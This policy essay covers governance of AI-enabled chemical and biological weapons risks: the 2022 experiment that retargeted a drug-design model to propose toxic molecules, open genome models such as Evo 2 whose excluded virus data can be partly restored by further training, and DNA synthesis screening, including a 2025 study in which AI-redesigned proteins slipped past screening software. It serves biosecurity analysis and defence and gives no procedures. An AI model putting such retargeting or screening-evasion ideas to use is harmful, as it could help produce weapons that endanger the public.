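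Anthropic used to have a threshold for this kind of danger, which the Opus 4.6 system card describes as substantial help to the weapons programmes of states with moderate resources. The company dropped nuclear weapons from its thresholds in 2026 and has no equivalent now. The April edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company wants the policy to concentrate on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most". That is a reasonable way to allocate effort, but a bad result from the NNSA would not cross any threshold in the voluntary policy. Anthropic would have to decide what to do after seeing the result, which thresholds are supposed to prevent.

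Controls on materials can also weaken. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that the push to power AI data centres is undermining nuclear regulation. It is mainly about civilian nuclear power, but a government that loosens oversight of nuclear plants has less reason to expect materials law to make up for gaps in AI testing.

On balance, the argument justifies testing models less often for nuclear risks than for biological ones, but it doesn't justify stopping, especially since the NNSA already employs the specialists and an existing classifier costs little to run. The argument is weaker for radiological weapons, because radioactive sources are easier to obtain and one of the few published studies found that a model helped. A modest programme of private testing would be enough to find out whether that result holds for other models.

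## AI models that design molecules and genomes

Most of the tests described so far measure whether a chatbot can pass on existing knowledge. Some specialised models can propose molecules, proteins or whole genomes that nobody has made. Many of these models are small, free to download and built in university laboratories, so laws written for the largest AI companies mostly don't cover them.

### The 2022 toxic-molecule experiment

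Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, uses AI to look for new medicines. The Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to tell a 2021 conference how someone might misuse that technology. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors described the result in a 2022 paper, which Ekins presents in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. They admitted that they had never considered misuse before the invitation.

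The company's software proposes molecules and scores them with other models that predict their effects in the body. It normally rewards a useful effect and penalises toxicity. For the conference, the researchers made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours on the company's own server, it produced 40,000 molecules that scored within the range they had set. These included the nerve agent VX and several other known chemical warfare agents. Many of the rest were new, and the software predicted that some would be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

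The experiment showed that people who already have a good drug-design model can redirect it quickly and cheaply. It did not show that the new molecules are toxic, because nobody made or tested any of them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* makes the same distinction, and adds that the danger lies in how easy the change was, whatever the individual molecules do. If, hypothetically, 1% of the predictions were correct, the list would contain 400 extremely toxic substances, but an attacker would not know which ones they were.

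Making a new substance is also much harder than designing it. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, the weapons-policy scholar Margaret Kosal says that synthesising and safely handling even a known agent takes expertise in chemistry and engineering, and that a new one is harder still because nobody has studied its properties. In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) add that an attacker would find older agents easier to make, but they still call the result a wake-up call. They work at the Spiez Laboratory and ETH Zurich, which jointly organise the conference.

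A state weapons programme might have more use for a new agent, because it has the chemists and could want one that other countries' detectors and treatments were not designed for. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what skilled teams could do than of what terrorists could do with only a laptop.

### New molecules under the Chemical Weapons Convention

It would be easy to assume that a molecule missing from every list of banned chemicals is legal. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have lists, called schedules, but its definition of a chemical weapon does not depend on them. Under what lawyers call the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it meets two conditions:

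- The person who has it intends it for a purpose the convention permits, such as medicine, industry, research or protection against chemical weapons.
- The type and quantity of the chemical fit that purpose.

All 40,000 molecules would therefore be chemical weapons if someone made them to poison people. The Biological Weapons Convention applies a similar criterion to germs and toxins.

The schedules determine which chemicals and plants member states must declare and which ones inspectors routinely check. *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons* calls this system too rigid for new substances and points to the Novichok nerve agents, whose designers deliberately avoided matching the listed compounds. Member states added Novichok agents to the schedules only in 2019, the year after one was used in an attack in England. A model that proposes thousands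 of unlisted molecules in an afternoon makes this weakness worse, because inspectors would have no routine reason to look for any of them, even though the ban would cover them all.

The criterion also gives regulators little power over the models. It depends on what someone intends to do with a chemical, and a file of predicted structures is not a chemical. A person who generated one as part of a weapons programme could be breaking the ban on development. But a company that publishes a molecule generator for drug research has a peaceful purpose, and the convention doesn't require it to find out what else the generator can do.

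### What the OPCW has done about AI

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2018 its scientific advisers recommended that it keep assessing AI, and in June 2022 they held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry. The OPCW hosted a conference on AI with Morocco in October 2024, which drew 190 participants. It then appointed a working group of 15 experts, who met during 2025 and published their findings in OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

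The group found that AI is already changing the parts of chemistry that matter most to the convention. It was particularly interested in automated laboratories that customers can operate remotely. These are still mostly research facilities, but they could reduce the need for hands-on skill and change the signs inspectors look for.

Several of its 16 recommendations deal with misuse. They call for the OPCW to keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, focusing on those that don't check who their users are, and to warn these companies about the risks. They also call for a list of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of queries, to help national authorities recognise misuse. Other recommendations are that the OPCW hire people who understand AI and use it in its own work, for instance to process states' declarations or train inspectors.

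These are sensible steps for an organisation whose members are states. But the 16 recommendations include no standard test of what a chemistry model can do and no new duty for its developer, so a vendor that receives a warning from the OPCW can ignore it.

The fourteenth recommendation is for the OPCW to explore AI tools that map the chemicals related to known warfare agents, including ways of making them that existing controls might miss. The organisation could then prepare its detectors and propose additions to the schedules. This is the most delicate of the recommendations because the resulting catalogue would also be very useful to a weapons programme. The 2022 experiment produced something similar on a small scale, and the researchers had to decide how much to withhold.

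### The 2023 proposal on biological design tools

A biological design model is a specialised model that learns from data such as DNA or protein sequences and predicts or designs new ones. Some predict how a protein folds, which helps chemists develop drugs. Others design proteins to a given specification or write stretches of genome. Zakaria (2026) warns in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that the same models could help someone develop a new pathogen or get around existing countermeasures.

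Convergence Analysis listed *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, a policy proposal by Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023), beside WMDP as a complement to legislation. Moulange and colleagues think design tools could speed up weapons work and also "raise the ceiling of harm" by making possible a pathogen worse than any that exists. They expect the first misuse to come from well-resourced and technically skilled groups, such as state programmes, so an uplift trial with novices would be the wrong test for that danger.

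The proposal sets out 25 measures, and its authors consider seven of them particularly promising:

- *Evaluations for dangerous capabilities.* If a test finds one, the developer can pause the work, restrict access or tighten security.
- *Vulnerability reporting.* Users get a way to tell the developer about worrying behaviour.
- *Structured access.* The developer keeps the model on a server and lets approved users send it requests.
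- *Know your customer.* Developers check who their users are, as banks do.
- *Screening of DNA orders.* Suppliers check what customers want them to make.
- *Secure laboratory equipment.* Machines that print DNA, for example, would refuse to make certain pathogens.
- *Shared infrastructure.* Governments pay for secure servers where developers can host their models.

The proposal includes the last measure largely because of the expense of structured access. A university group can post a model online for free, but hosting it on a server costs money for as long as anyone uses it. Moulange and colleagues acknowledge that structured access and customer checks cannot work once a developer has released the weights. Scientists have good reason to release models openly, because others can then reproduce and correct their work, and many would have to give up this benefit under the proposal.

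Little of this has become law. Pannu and colleagues report the clearest voluntary result, in which more than 100 people, many of them academic developers, signed commitments to evaluate their systems for safety and security concerns before release. The commitments had no enforcement. Two and a half years later, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) relayed a warning from researchers at six universities that developers often release new biological models without even basic safety assessments.

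### Why training computation is a poor guide here

Executive Order 14110 was the only attempt to put a legal duty on developers of these models. Its interim reporting rule covered models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training took more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. The lower threshold was meant to account for the small size of biological models, but most of them still fell below it.

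Moulange and colleagues calculated that RoseTTAFold, a popular open-source model that predicts protein structures, took at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ operations to train, about 1/270 of the threshold. The computing would have cost around $10,000. Smith, Rose and colleagues give a figure for AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's better-known structure predictor, in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*. The table also includes Evo 2, a much larger model that writes and analyses DNA, with a figure calculated from its size and training data.

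| Model | Operations used in training | Compared with 10²³ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoseTTAFold | 3.7 × 10²⁰ at most | 0.4% |
| AlphaFold 2 | about 3 × 10²¹ | 3% |
| Evo 2 | about 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 22 times as much |

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁰ would cover RoseTTAFold, but also many harmless university projects. A more basic problem is that computation is only loosely related to danger in this field. A language model trained with more computation usually gets better at most tasks, including dangerous ones, but a biological model's abilities depend much more on its data and purpose. A huge model of plant genomes might be of no use to an attacker, while a small model that predicts which mutations let a virus escape immunity could be a serious concern.

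The rule had another gap because its lower threshold applied to models trained on biological sequences. The 2022 drug-design software was trained on molecules, so a model like it would have been subject to the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations, far more than any molecule generator of that kind uses.

To set better technical conditions, the Commerce Department would have needed an agreed description of a dangerous biological tool, which Moulange and colleagues thought did not exist. They suggested borrowing from US policy on risky research, which lists particular kinds of experiment, such as changing which hosts a pathogen can infect. A definition based on such functions would be harder to apply than a count of operations, but it would at least describe the danger.

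### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

The Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in California, released Evo 2 in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Under the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

The order would have covered a model of this size, but the remaining laws do not. Its training compute is below both the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and California's of 10²⁶, and those thresholds apply only to general-purpose models anyway.

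As a voluntary precaution, Evo 2's developers excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants. In the developers' own checks, the model did poorly on such viruses, as they had hoped.

There was already reason to doubt how long this would last. The developers of an earlier open genome model had left out the same kind of viruses. Pannu and colleagues report that other scientists undid this precaution within a few weeks by training the model further, and conclude that it did little to reduce the real risk. Later tests of Evo 2 by outside researchers also indicated that people who have the weights can restore part of the missing ability. The unlearning experiments on WMDP had run into the same problem with open-weight language models.

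Leaving data out of training still stops a casual user from getting dangerous output immediately, and a determined user needs skill, computing power and suitable data to get around this. Like unlearning, it would be more effective for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but it makes the model less useful to virologists.

Retraining a model takes far less computation than building one, so the main remaining obstacle is getting the right data. Bettelheim and Owens report that researchers are particularly concerned about data linking a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Data holders could withhold it even after the weights of every good model are public, provided it isn't already online.

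Genome design has also moved past the stage that the chemical experiment reached in 2022. In August 2026 a Stanford team reported that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus, so AI-designed genomes are no longer all untested predictions. The result doesn't show whether a malicious user could do the same with a human pathogen.

### Expert assessments in place of tests

If computation is a poor guide, the government can assess each tool individually. Smith and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, advise it to start with risk assessments, which are simpler than tests. Specialists read the scientific literature, talk to developers and other experts, and judge what a tool could contribute to a weapon.

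Their first reason is that the tools vary. A question set for chatbots works on nearly any chatbot, but a test of whether a protein-design tool can produce new toxins is useless for software that assembles genomes. Each type of tool would need its own test and often its own specialists to run it.

It is also unclear which tools are worth the effort. For language models, a government can start with a handful of rich companies, but universities and firms worldwide make biological tools. Nobody knows which step in making a weapon holds attackers back most. A tool that reduces the number of experiments might matter most to a poorly funded group, while a state might gain more from one that designs new agents.

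An assessment takes few enough resources to cover many tools and can show which few need a closer look. Red-teamers could then probe those, and their findings could become automated tests for later models. The Centre would therefore test only as a later step, where the literature and the experts cannot settle the question.

The Centre and RAND have since tried the approach on a large scale. They rated 57 state-of-the-art tools for their Global Risk Index, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. They marked 13 as Red, meaning high concern, and 15 as Amber, meaning they need case-by-case follow-up. Several of the Red tools have capabilities such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. The other 29 tools fell into neither group, which is useful for a regulator who wants to avoid restricting harmless research.

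RAND acknowledges that ratings like this go out of date quickly, so it is building an observatory that will search for new tools, sort them with the help of a language model and pass the worrying ones to experts. RAND will publish summaries and give the details to trusted governments. Developers will also get a calculator for rating their own models, though RAND says it will not work as a safety certificate. That caution is sensible because developers supply the answers and could adjust them to get a low score.

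Experts who assess a tool from published papers will mostly learn what its developers chose to measure. A biologist who built a tool to design vaccines, for example, may never have checked whether it could also help cause disease. Two panels could also rate the same tool differently. These weaknesses matter less for now than they would for a frontier model, because no law attaches a duty to a Red rating. If one did, developers would challenge the ratings, and a regulator would probably need test results to defend them.

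### Tests that create a hazard

Smith and colleagues also argue that, even if testers have plenty of money and expertise, writing a test could produce a record that helps an attacker. An evaluation may have a tester use the tool for a task that someone making a weapon would have to complete, and whoever writes the evaluation has to work out how to do that task and record the method.

The problem is worse for design tools than for chatbots. WMDP could test neighbouring knowledge and leave out the most sensitive questions. But the most direct way to find out whether a design tool can design something dangerous is to have it try, and a successful test leaves the tester with the design. To be certain that the design works, the tester would have to make it, which would be reckless and could breach the weapons conventions. Scoring the designs with another model avoids the laboratory but produces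 only a prediction, as in 2022.

That experiment persuaded governments and scientists to take the danger seriously, which a literature review probably would not have done, but it also left a company with a list of 40,000 candidate poisons. The researchers withheld details of the method, and Ekins says the journal's editor and reviewers cut more. He now asks whether the work should have been done at all, and wants researchers to weigh the benefits and risks before they begin such a project.

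Testers can reduce the hazard by choosing harmless targets that require similar skills, or by keeping the test inside a government laboratory. Using harmless targets makes the result less certain. Secrecy prevents outsiders from judging the quality of the test, as it does in nuclear testing. A law requiring a full capability test for every biological model would create records of these tests at hundreds of laboratories, many with weak security. There is a strong case for limiting the most realistic tests to a few tools and a few testers.

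### Managed access

Neither approach settles what to do about a tool that turns out to be dangerous. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, has proposed a framework for managed access, a more detailed version of structured access. The framework, described in NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, has three elements: risk levels for tools, tiers of access, and ways to verify that a user is legitimate. For instance, a low-risk tool could stay open to everyone, while a university virologist would have to prove who she is before using a riskier one.

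This suits the evidence better than a single rule for all biological models, and the RAND ratings could supply the risk levels. But it has to begin before release, and it works only if someone pays for the servers and identity checks and competing developers don't offer a similar tool for free.

Biological tools are hard to use, and the skill they demand has acted as an unplanned safeguard. A general-purpose AI agent that can plan, write code and run other software could operate them for someone who lacks that skill. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) examines this combination. It concentrates on tools that contribute materially to biological design and engineering, and sets aside many that serve defence or quality control. Developers of managed tools would have to check the person behind the agent. For open tools, the only remaining filter might be the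 one on the agent, which belongs to a different company.

A RAND report from August 2026 argues that no single control will be enough. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the report sets out nine measures against a large AI-enabled attack, including protecting biological tools and datasets and limiting access to the materials for a weapon. It also counts public health preparedness as a deterrent, because an attack is less attractive if it is likely to fail.

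### The 2026 bills on biological data

Data may be the last thing a developer or government can still control, so the bills on biological data before Congress in 2026 look relevant. They come largely from the work of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up to advise on biotechnology and national security.

Senator Todd Young, the commission's chair, introduced the Web of Biological Data Act with three colleagues from both parties on 11 June. According to NSCEB's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would direct the Energy Secretary to create a single point of entry where researchers can find high-quality biological data, which is currently scattered.

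The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act, which reached the House in March, would have NIST write standards for making biological data usable in AI models (NSCEB, *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act*, 2026). Certain federally funded research would have to meet minimum requirements so that its data is ready for AI.

OpenAI endorsed both bills in September, along with a third, the Scale Biology Act. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats* reports the company's view that they will help prevent AI from accelerating the threat of biological weapons. That is a generous reading of the two data bills, whose main purpose, according to NSCEB's *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026), is to keep the United States ahead in AI and biotechnology by giving its researchers easier access to good data. Better data would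 help people design vaccines and detect outbreaks, but it would also make biological models more capable in general, including at tasks that could help an attacker.

The two bills' effect on security would depend on details the agencies would have to settle. The agencies could use a single entry point to check who is requesting the most sensitive virus data, and common standards could include a label for datasets that need such a check. Without those controls, the bills would make the data easier for nearly everyone to find and train models on.

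## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

An AI-designed genome is a text file until someone makes the DNA. The team from Stanford and the Arc Institute that designed viruses with AI had to build them to find out whether they worked. It reported 16 that did, all of which infect bacteria, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Laboratories usually order synthetic DNA from specialised companies, which receive the sequence as a file and send back the molecule. These companies can refuse a dangerous order whether the customer got the sequence from a model or copied it from a published paper.

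Researchers showed in 2002 that they could make poliovirus chemically, and suppliers had software for screening orders by the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol. The US health department, HHS, published its first screening guidance in 2010.

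### How a supplier checks an order

The 2010 guidance divides the work into sequence screening, customer screening and follow-up. Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* describes the usual method of sequence screening. Software compares the order with a public database of known sequences and finds the closest match. If that match is associated with a harmful pathogen, specialists at the company review the order and look into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

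The closest match matters because dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives. The 2024 federal framework defined a "sequence of concern" as a stretch of DNA whose best match, either as DNA or as the protein it encodes, belonged to a regulated pathogen or toxin. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the framework exempted sequences that also occur, letter for letter, in an unregulated organism. Without that exemption, suppliers would have had to investigate many customers ordering common bacterial genes.

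The 2024 framework had suppliers check each window of 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA and RNA), with a planned reduction to 50. Three nucleotides encode one amino acid of a protein, so a 200-nucleotide window covers up to 66 amino acids and a 50-nucleotide window only 16. Shorter windows catch smaller pieces of a dangerous gene, but a short piece is more likely to resemble a harmless sequence.

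AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists three free, open-source tools that suppliers can use to screen orders: the Common Mechanism, SecureDNA and SeqScreen Nano. Most of the burden of screening is staff time and lost business. Jason Gammack, a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, while a competitor that skips it may win the order. Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, call this a collective action problem. Anthropic cited a similar problem when it dropped its promise to pause, but much of the DNA synthesis industry has asked for a law.

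### A thousand flags for ten dangerous orders

Nobody knows how many orders come from people who mean harm, but the number is surely tiny, so screening has the same problem with false alarms as Anthropic's nuclear classifier. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 orders are dangerous, that the software detects 95% of these, and that it wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

Correct flags = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alarms = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

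The supplier gets about 1,009 flagged orders, of which 9 or 10, fewer than 1 in 100, are dangerous. If each review took two hours, reviewing them all would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly one employee's working year.

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 110 flags, including the same 9 or 10 dangerous orders. If a shorter window raised the rate to 3%, there would be about 3,000 flags. Improving detection from 95% to 99% would hardly change the workload, but it would catch two more dangerous orders for every 500,000 processed, and catching even one could matter far more than the time wasted on false alarms.

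A DNA supplier can deal with false alarms more easily than a chatbot's developer because it can hold an order while it calls the customer's university. A chatbot has to answer within seconds, usually without knowing who is asking.

### The 2025 study of redesigned proteins

Screening by resemblance works best against threats that resemble sequences already in the database. AI design models can propose a protein that may do the same thing as a natural one despite having a very different sequence. A Microsoft-led team tested whether screening software would recognise such proteins and published the results in *Science* in October 2025.

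The researchers used AI to redesign known proteins of concern, then ran the corresponding sequences through software that suppliers use. The experiment took place entirely on computers. The software missed some of the redesigned proteins, Hindustan Times reports, although it was good at recognising the natural originals.

The researchers reported the problem to the software developers, who wrote patches and sent them to suppliers before the paper appeared. The researchers then tested the tools again. Detection had improved considerably, but the patched software still missed a small share of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work.

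Nobody made the redesigned proteins to test whether they work. Many probably do nothing, and it matters little if a supplier misses those. The researchers had to rely on predictions to decide which misses mattered, so the detection rates depend on how good the predictions are. Making the proteins would have settled the question but would have been dangerous, as it would have been with the toxic molecules of 2022.

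The paper left out details that could help someone repeat the evasion. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Geneva nonprofit that also runs the Common Mechanism, holds the sensitive data and code. It gives them only to researchers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Other specialists can therefore verify the work, though someone has to keep paying for vetting researchers.

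The repair was also temporary. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua Monrad, Schmitt and Tessa Alexanian (2026) write for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio that AI agents are now so capable that many current screening protocols need further patches. They also report new techniques for assembling genomes from short pieces of DNA, and conclude that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself. The conclusion is notable because Alexanian has spent years building screening tools.

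### The 2024 framework and Executive Order 14292

President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to the first federal screening rule that affected buyers. The White House science office, OSTP, released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024 and presented it as a way to manage the risks of AI. Researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from companies that followed the framework.

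Suppliers chose their own screening software and declared their own compliance. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *6 Key Actions for Compliance* (2025) notes that suppliers were to apply NIST's standards for judging software where these existed. A supplier with weak software could therefore claim to comply, and a university could not easily have discovered the weakness.

President Trump's Executive Order 14292, signed on 5 May 2025, gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The deadline passed in August 2025 without a new framework. The old one had scheduled the shorter window and a stricter definition of a sequence of concern for 13 October 2026.

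Under that definition, suppliers would have had to recognise sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. That is the right aim, given what the Microsoft-led team found, but it is much harder to put into software than a comparison with a list. Eleven days before the change, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) pointed out that the government had still not issued the promised guidance. For about 18 months, suppliers had to prepare for both an old rule that the government had said it would change and a new rule that it had not published.

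### How NSTM-6 works

The replacement came on 5 November 2026 as the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how the parts fit together:

1. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified "Adherent Suppliers".
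2. The supplier runs every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST has verified. It also verifies its customers and keeps records for at least eight years.
3. NIST writes the standards and maintains the list and algorithm that define sequences of concern. It red-teams both screeners and suppliers to see what they catch.
4. Screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Suppliers report concerns they could not resolve.
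5. A violation can end a researcher's funding immediately and make them ineligible for more for up to five years. It can also count against the whole institution.

The table shows what changed from the 2024 framework.

| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest window or order | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Screening software | Supplier's choice | Verified by NIST |
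| Evidence of compliance | Supplier's own statement | Certification and red-teaming |
| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | Machine must also refuse unauthorised jobs |
| Reports of suspicious orders | From suppliers | From suppliers and screeners |

The third step is the biggest improvement because a university no longer has to trust a supplier's description of its own software. NIST will have tested the software by trying to get dangerous sequences past it. Wang (2026), relaying reporting by *Science* in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, writes that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

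The penalties rely partly on the False Claims Act, under which someone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, so a laboratory manager who notices forbidden purchases could have a financial reason to report them. Under California's SB 53, by comparison, only the attorney general can seek penalties.

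Badly designed reporting procedures could send the FBI mostly false alarms. In the earlier example, a screener that passed on every flag would send the FBI about 1,000 names for every 100,000 orders, and more than 99% of those names would belong to people doing legitimate work. Agents might soon stop reading the reports carefully. NIST is supposed to standardise the procedures, and how well reporting works will depend heavily on whether a person reviews each flag before it leaves the company.

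The policy takes effect in phases over 340 days and reaches full force in October 2027. That leaves NIST little time to write standards and verify screeners, especially since its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy doubts that NIST will get the money. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, also expects a heavy workload for biosafety officers at research institutions. *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* (2025) warned that the earlier rules might place a large burden on institutions for little extra protection. NIST's red-teaming, if funded, addresses part of that objection.

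### Buyers and machines outside the policy

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. A supplier that serves both federal grantees and private customers may decide to screen everyone, because running two systems is inconvenient, and Esvelt hopes that many will. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. An attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the policy leaves out many of the people it is meant to stop.

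The policy also does less about benchtop synthesizers that laboratories already own. These machines print DNA on site, so no supplier sees the sequence. New machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that older machines remain in use, and that the policy encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

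Esvelt also criticizes the 50-nucleotide limit, because a customer could order many shorter pieces from several suppliers. Screening shorter pieces would produce more false alarms, and one supplier cannot see what another has sold. Gronvall adds that people can alter DNA without ordering any made from scratch. She considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural pandemics.

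Certification may create a smaller problem by helping attackers identify suppliers that might let an order through. One of Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 is to leave attackers too unsure to do this easily. But buyers need to know which suppliers are certified, and anyone who knows that can work out which are not. This would matter much less if every supplier had to be certified.

### S. 3741 and H.R. 10197

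The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) would direct the Commerce Department to make DNA synthesis companies screen their orders and customers. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the bill in January 2026 with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, it covers every company that sells to US customers and provides for audits and adversarial testing, in which testers try to get past the screening.

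S. 3741 covers synthetic DNA but is also an attempt to reorganise federal biosecurity. It would set up a "sandbox" at NIST for trying out biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The government would also have to review its existing biosecurity powers, plan how to fill the gaps and begin carrying out the plan under current law.

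H.R. 10197 is the bipartisan bill in the House. The Nuclear Threat Initiative sees strengths in both bills and wants the sponsors to combine them early in the new Congress. Its combined version would cover suppliers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines, whether they sell to American or foreign customers. Commerce would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years, whereas NSTM-6 requires a review every four. NIST would test screeners against a range of sequences, including AI-designed ones.

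Both bills expire in January unless Congress passes them first, but they have unusually broad support. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all backed a June 2026 open letter asking for compulsory screening, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Screening would add little work for their companies, since DNA suppliers would do it. The suppliers also have a commercial interest in a universal rule, because it would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture among the risks, meaning that established companies could shape the rules to suit themselves. Free screening tools reduce this risk somewhat, but a small company would still need staff to review flagged orders.

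California has its own bill, AB 1864. Gammack welcomes it but warns that customers could easily get around state rules by ordering elsewhere. A federal statute would prevent this within the United States. NSTM-6 is only executive policy, so the next president could revoke it, as happened with Executive Order 14110.

### British, European and Chinese suppliers

Britain published screening guidance for suppliers and users of synthetic DNA in October 2024. The guidance relies on voluntary cooperation, which American suppliers now say is inadequate. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 would impose binding duties on sellers of synthetic DNA. The regulation needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. It would then apply across the single market regardless of who pays for the customer's research, whereas NSTM-6 depends on who pays.

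The differences matter because DNA is easy to mail, and a single badly regulated supplier can undermine the precautions of the others. China has about 34% of the world's synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk proposes that the United States and China discuss screening in their AI talks, partly because each could check the other's compliance relatively easily, without either having to reveal anything about its AI models.

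Hopkins expects American purchasing power to spread screening even without a treaty. A foreign supplier needs certification to sell to federally funded laboratories in the United States, and it may then find it simplest to screen all its orders. This should work for large exporters, but a company that sells only to private customers in its own country has no such incentive, and an attacker could order from it.

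### Why a rule can rely on this test

NSTM-6 gives a test result a direct legal effect, which laws on general-purpose models mostly do not. A screener that fails NIST's verification cannot serve an Adherent Supplier, and a federally funded laboratory cannot buy from a supplier without a verified screener. Legislators could take this step partly because testing whether software recognises a sequence is simpler than predicting whether a novice with a chatbot could carry out months of laboratory work.

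The test is also cheap to repeat. Suppose that NIST submits n dangerous sequences and the screener catches all of them. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that remains plausible:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 sequences without a miss, NIST could be fairly confident that the miss rate was below 1%, and after 3,000, that it was below 0.1%. A computer can process that many sequences quickly, so NIST can run the same set again after every update, whereas an uplift trial with human participants takes far longer to repeat.

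The calculation applies only to sequences like those in the test. An attacker would look for the kind that NIST left out, and the 2025 study showed that a new design model could make an excellent score irrelevant. A fixed set of test sequences could become as outdated as WMDP, but NIST can keep adding harder ones. NIST also maintains the definition of a sequence of concern, so it can update the test and the rule together. It needs staff and a budget to do this, but no new law.

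Applying the rule to a physical product also helps. A supplier that finds a problem before shipping can withhold the DNA, and its records may help investigators trace earlier orders. There are also relatively few suppliers, so inspecting them is more realistic than inspecting every laboratory or everyone who downloads a model.

Screening is losing the advantage of having few suppliers to cover. Customers with benchtop machines become small suppliers themselves, and techniques that build genomes from shorter pieces make companies that sell only short DNA relevant too. Monrad and colleagues accept that screening may become less robust than they once hoped and say they would give it lower priority if that happened. Sentinel Bio has started a second programme on other points in the supply chain, beginning with contract laboratories, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens. Their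 services and materials are harder to compare with a database, so their regulators would need different tests.

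## Ways to connect test results to legal duties

Tests of AI models are slower and less certain than tests of DNA-screening software, so legislators have to think harder about how to attach legal duties to the results. They have six main ways to do this, which differ in who chooses the test and how quickly that choice can change.

| Device | Who chooses the test | How the test can change | Nearest CBRN example |
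| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test named in a statute | Legislature | New statute | None; the EU AI Act names only a computation figure |
| Choice left to an agency | Agency | New rule | NIST's tests of DNA screeners under NSTM-6 |
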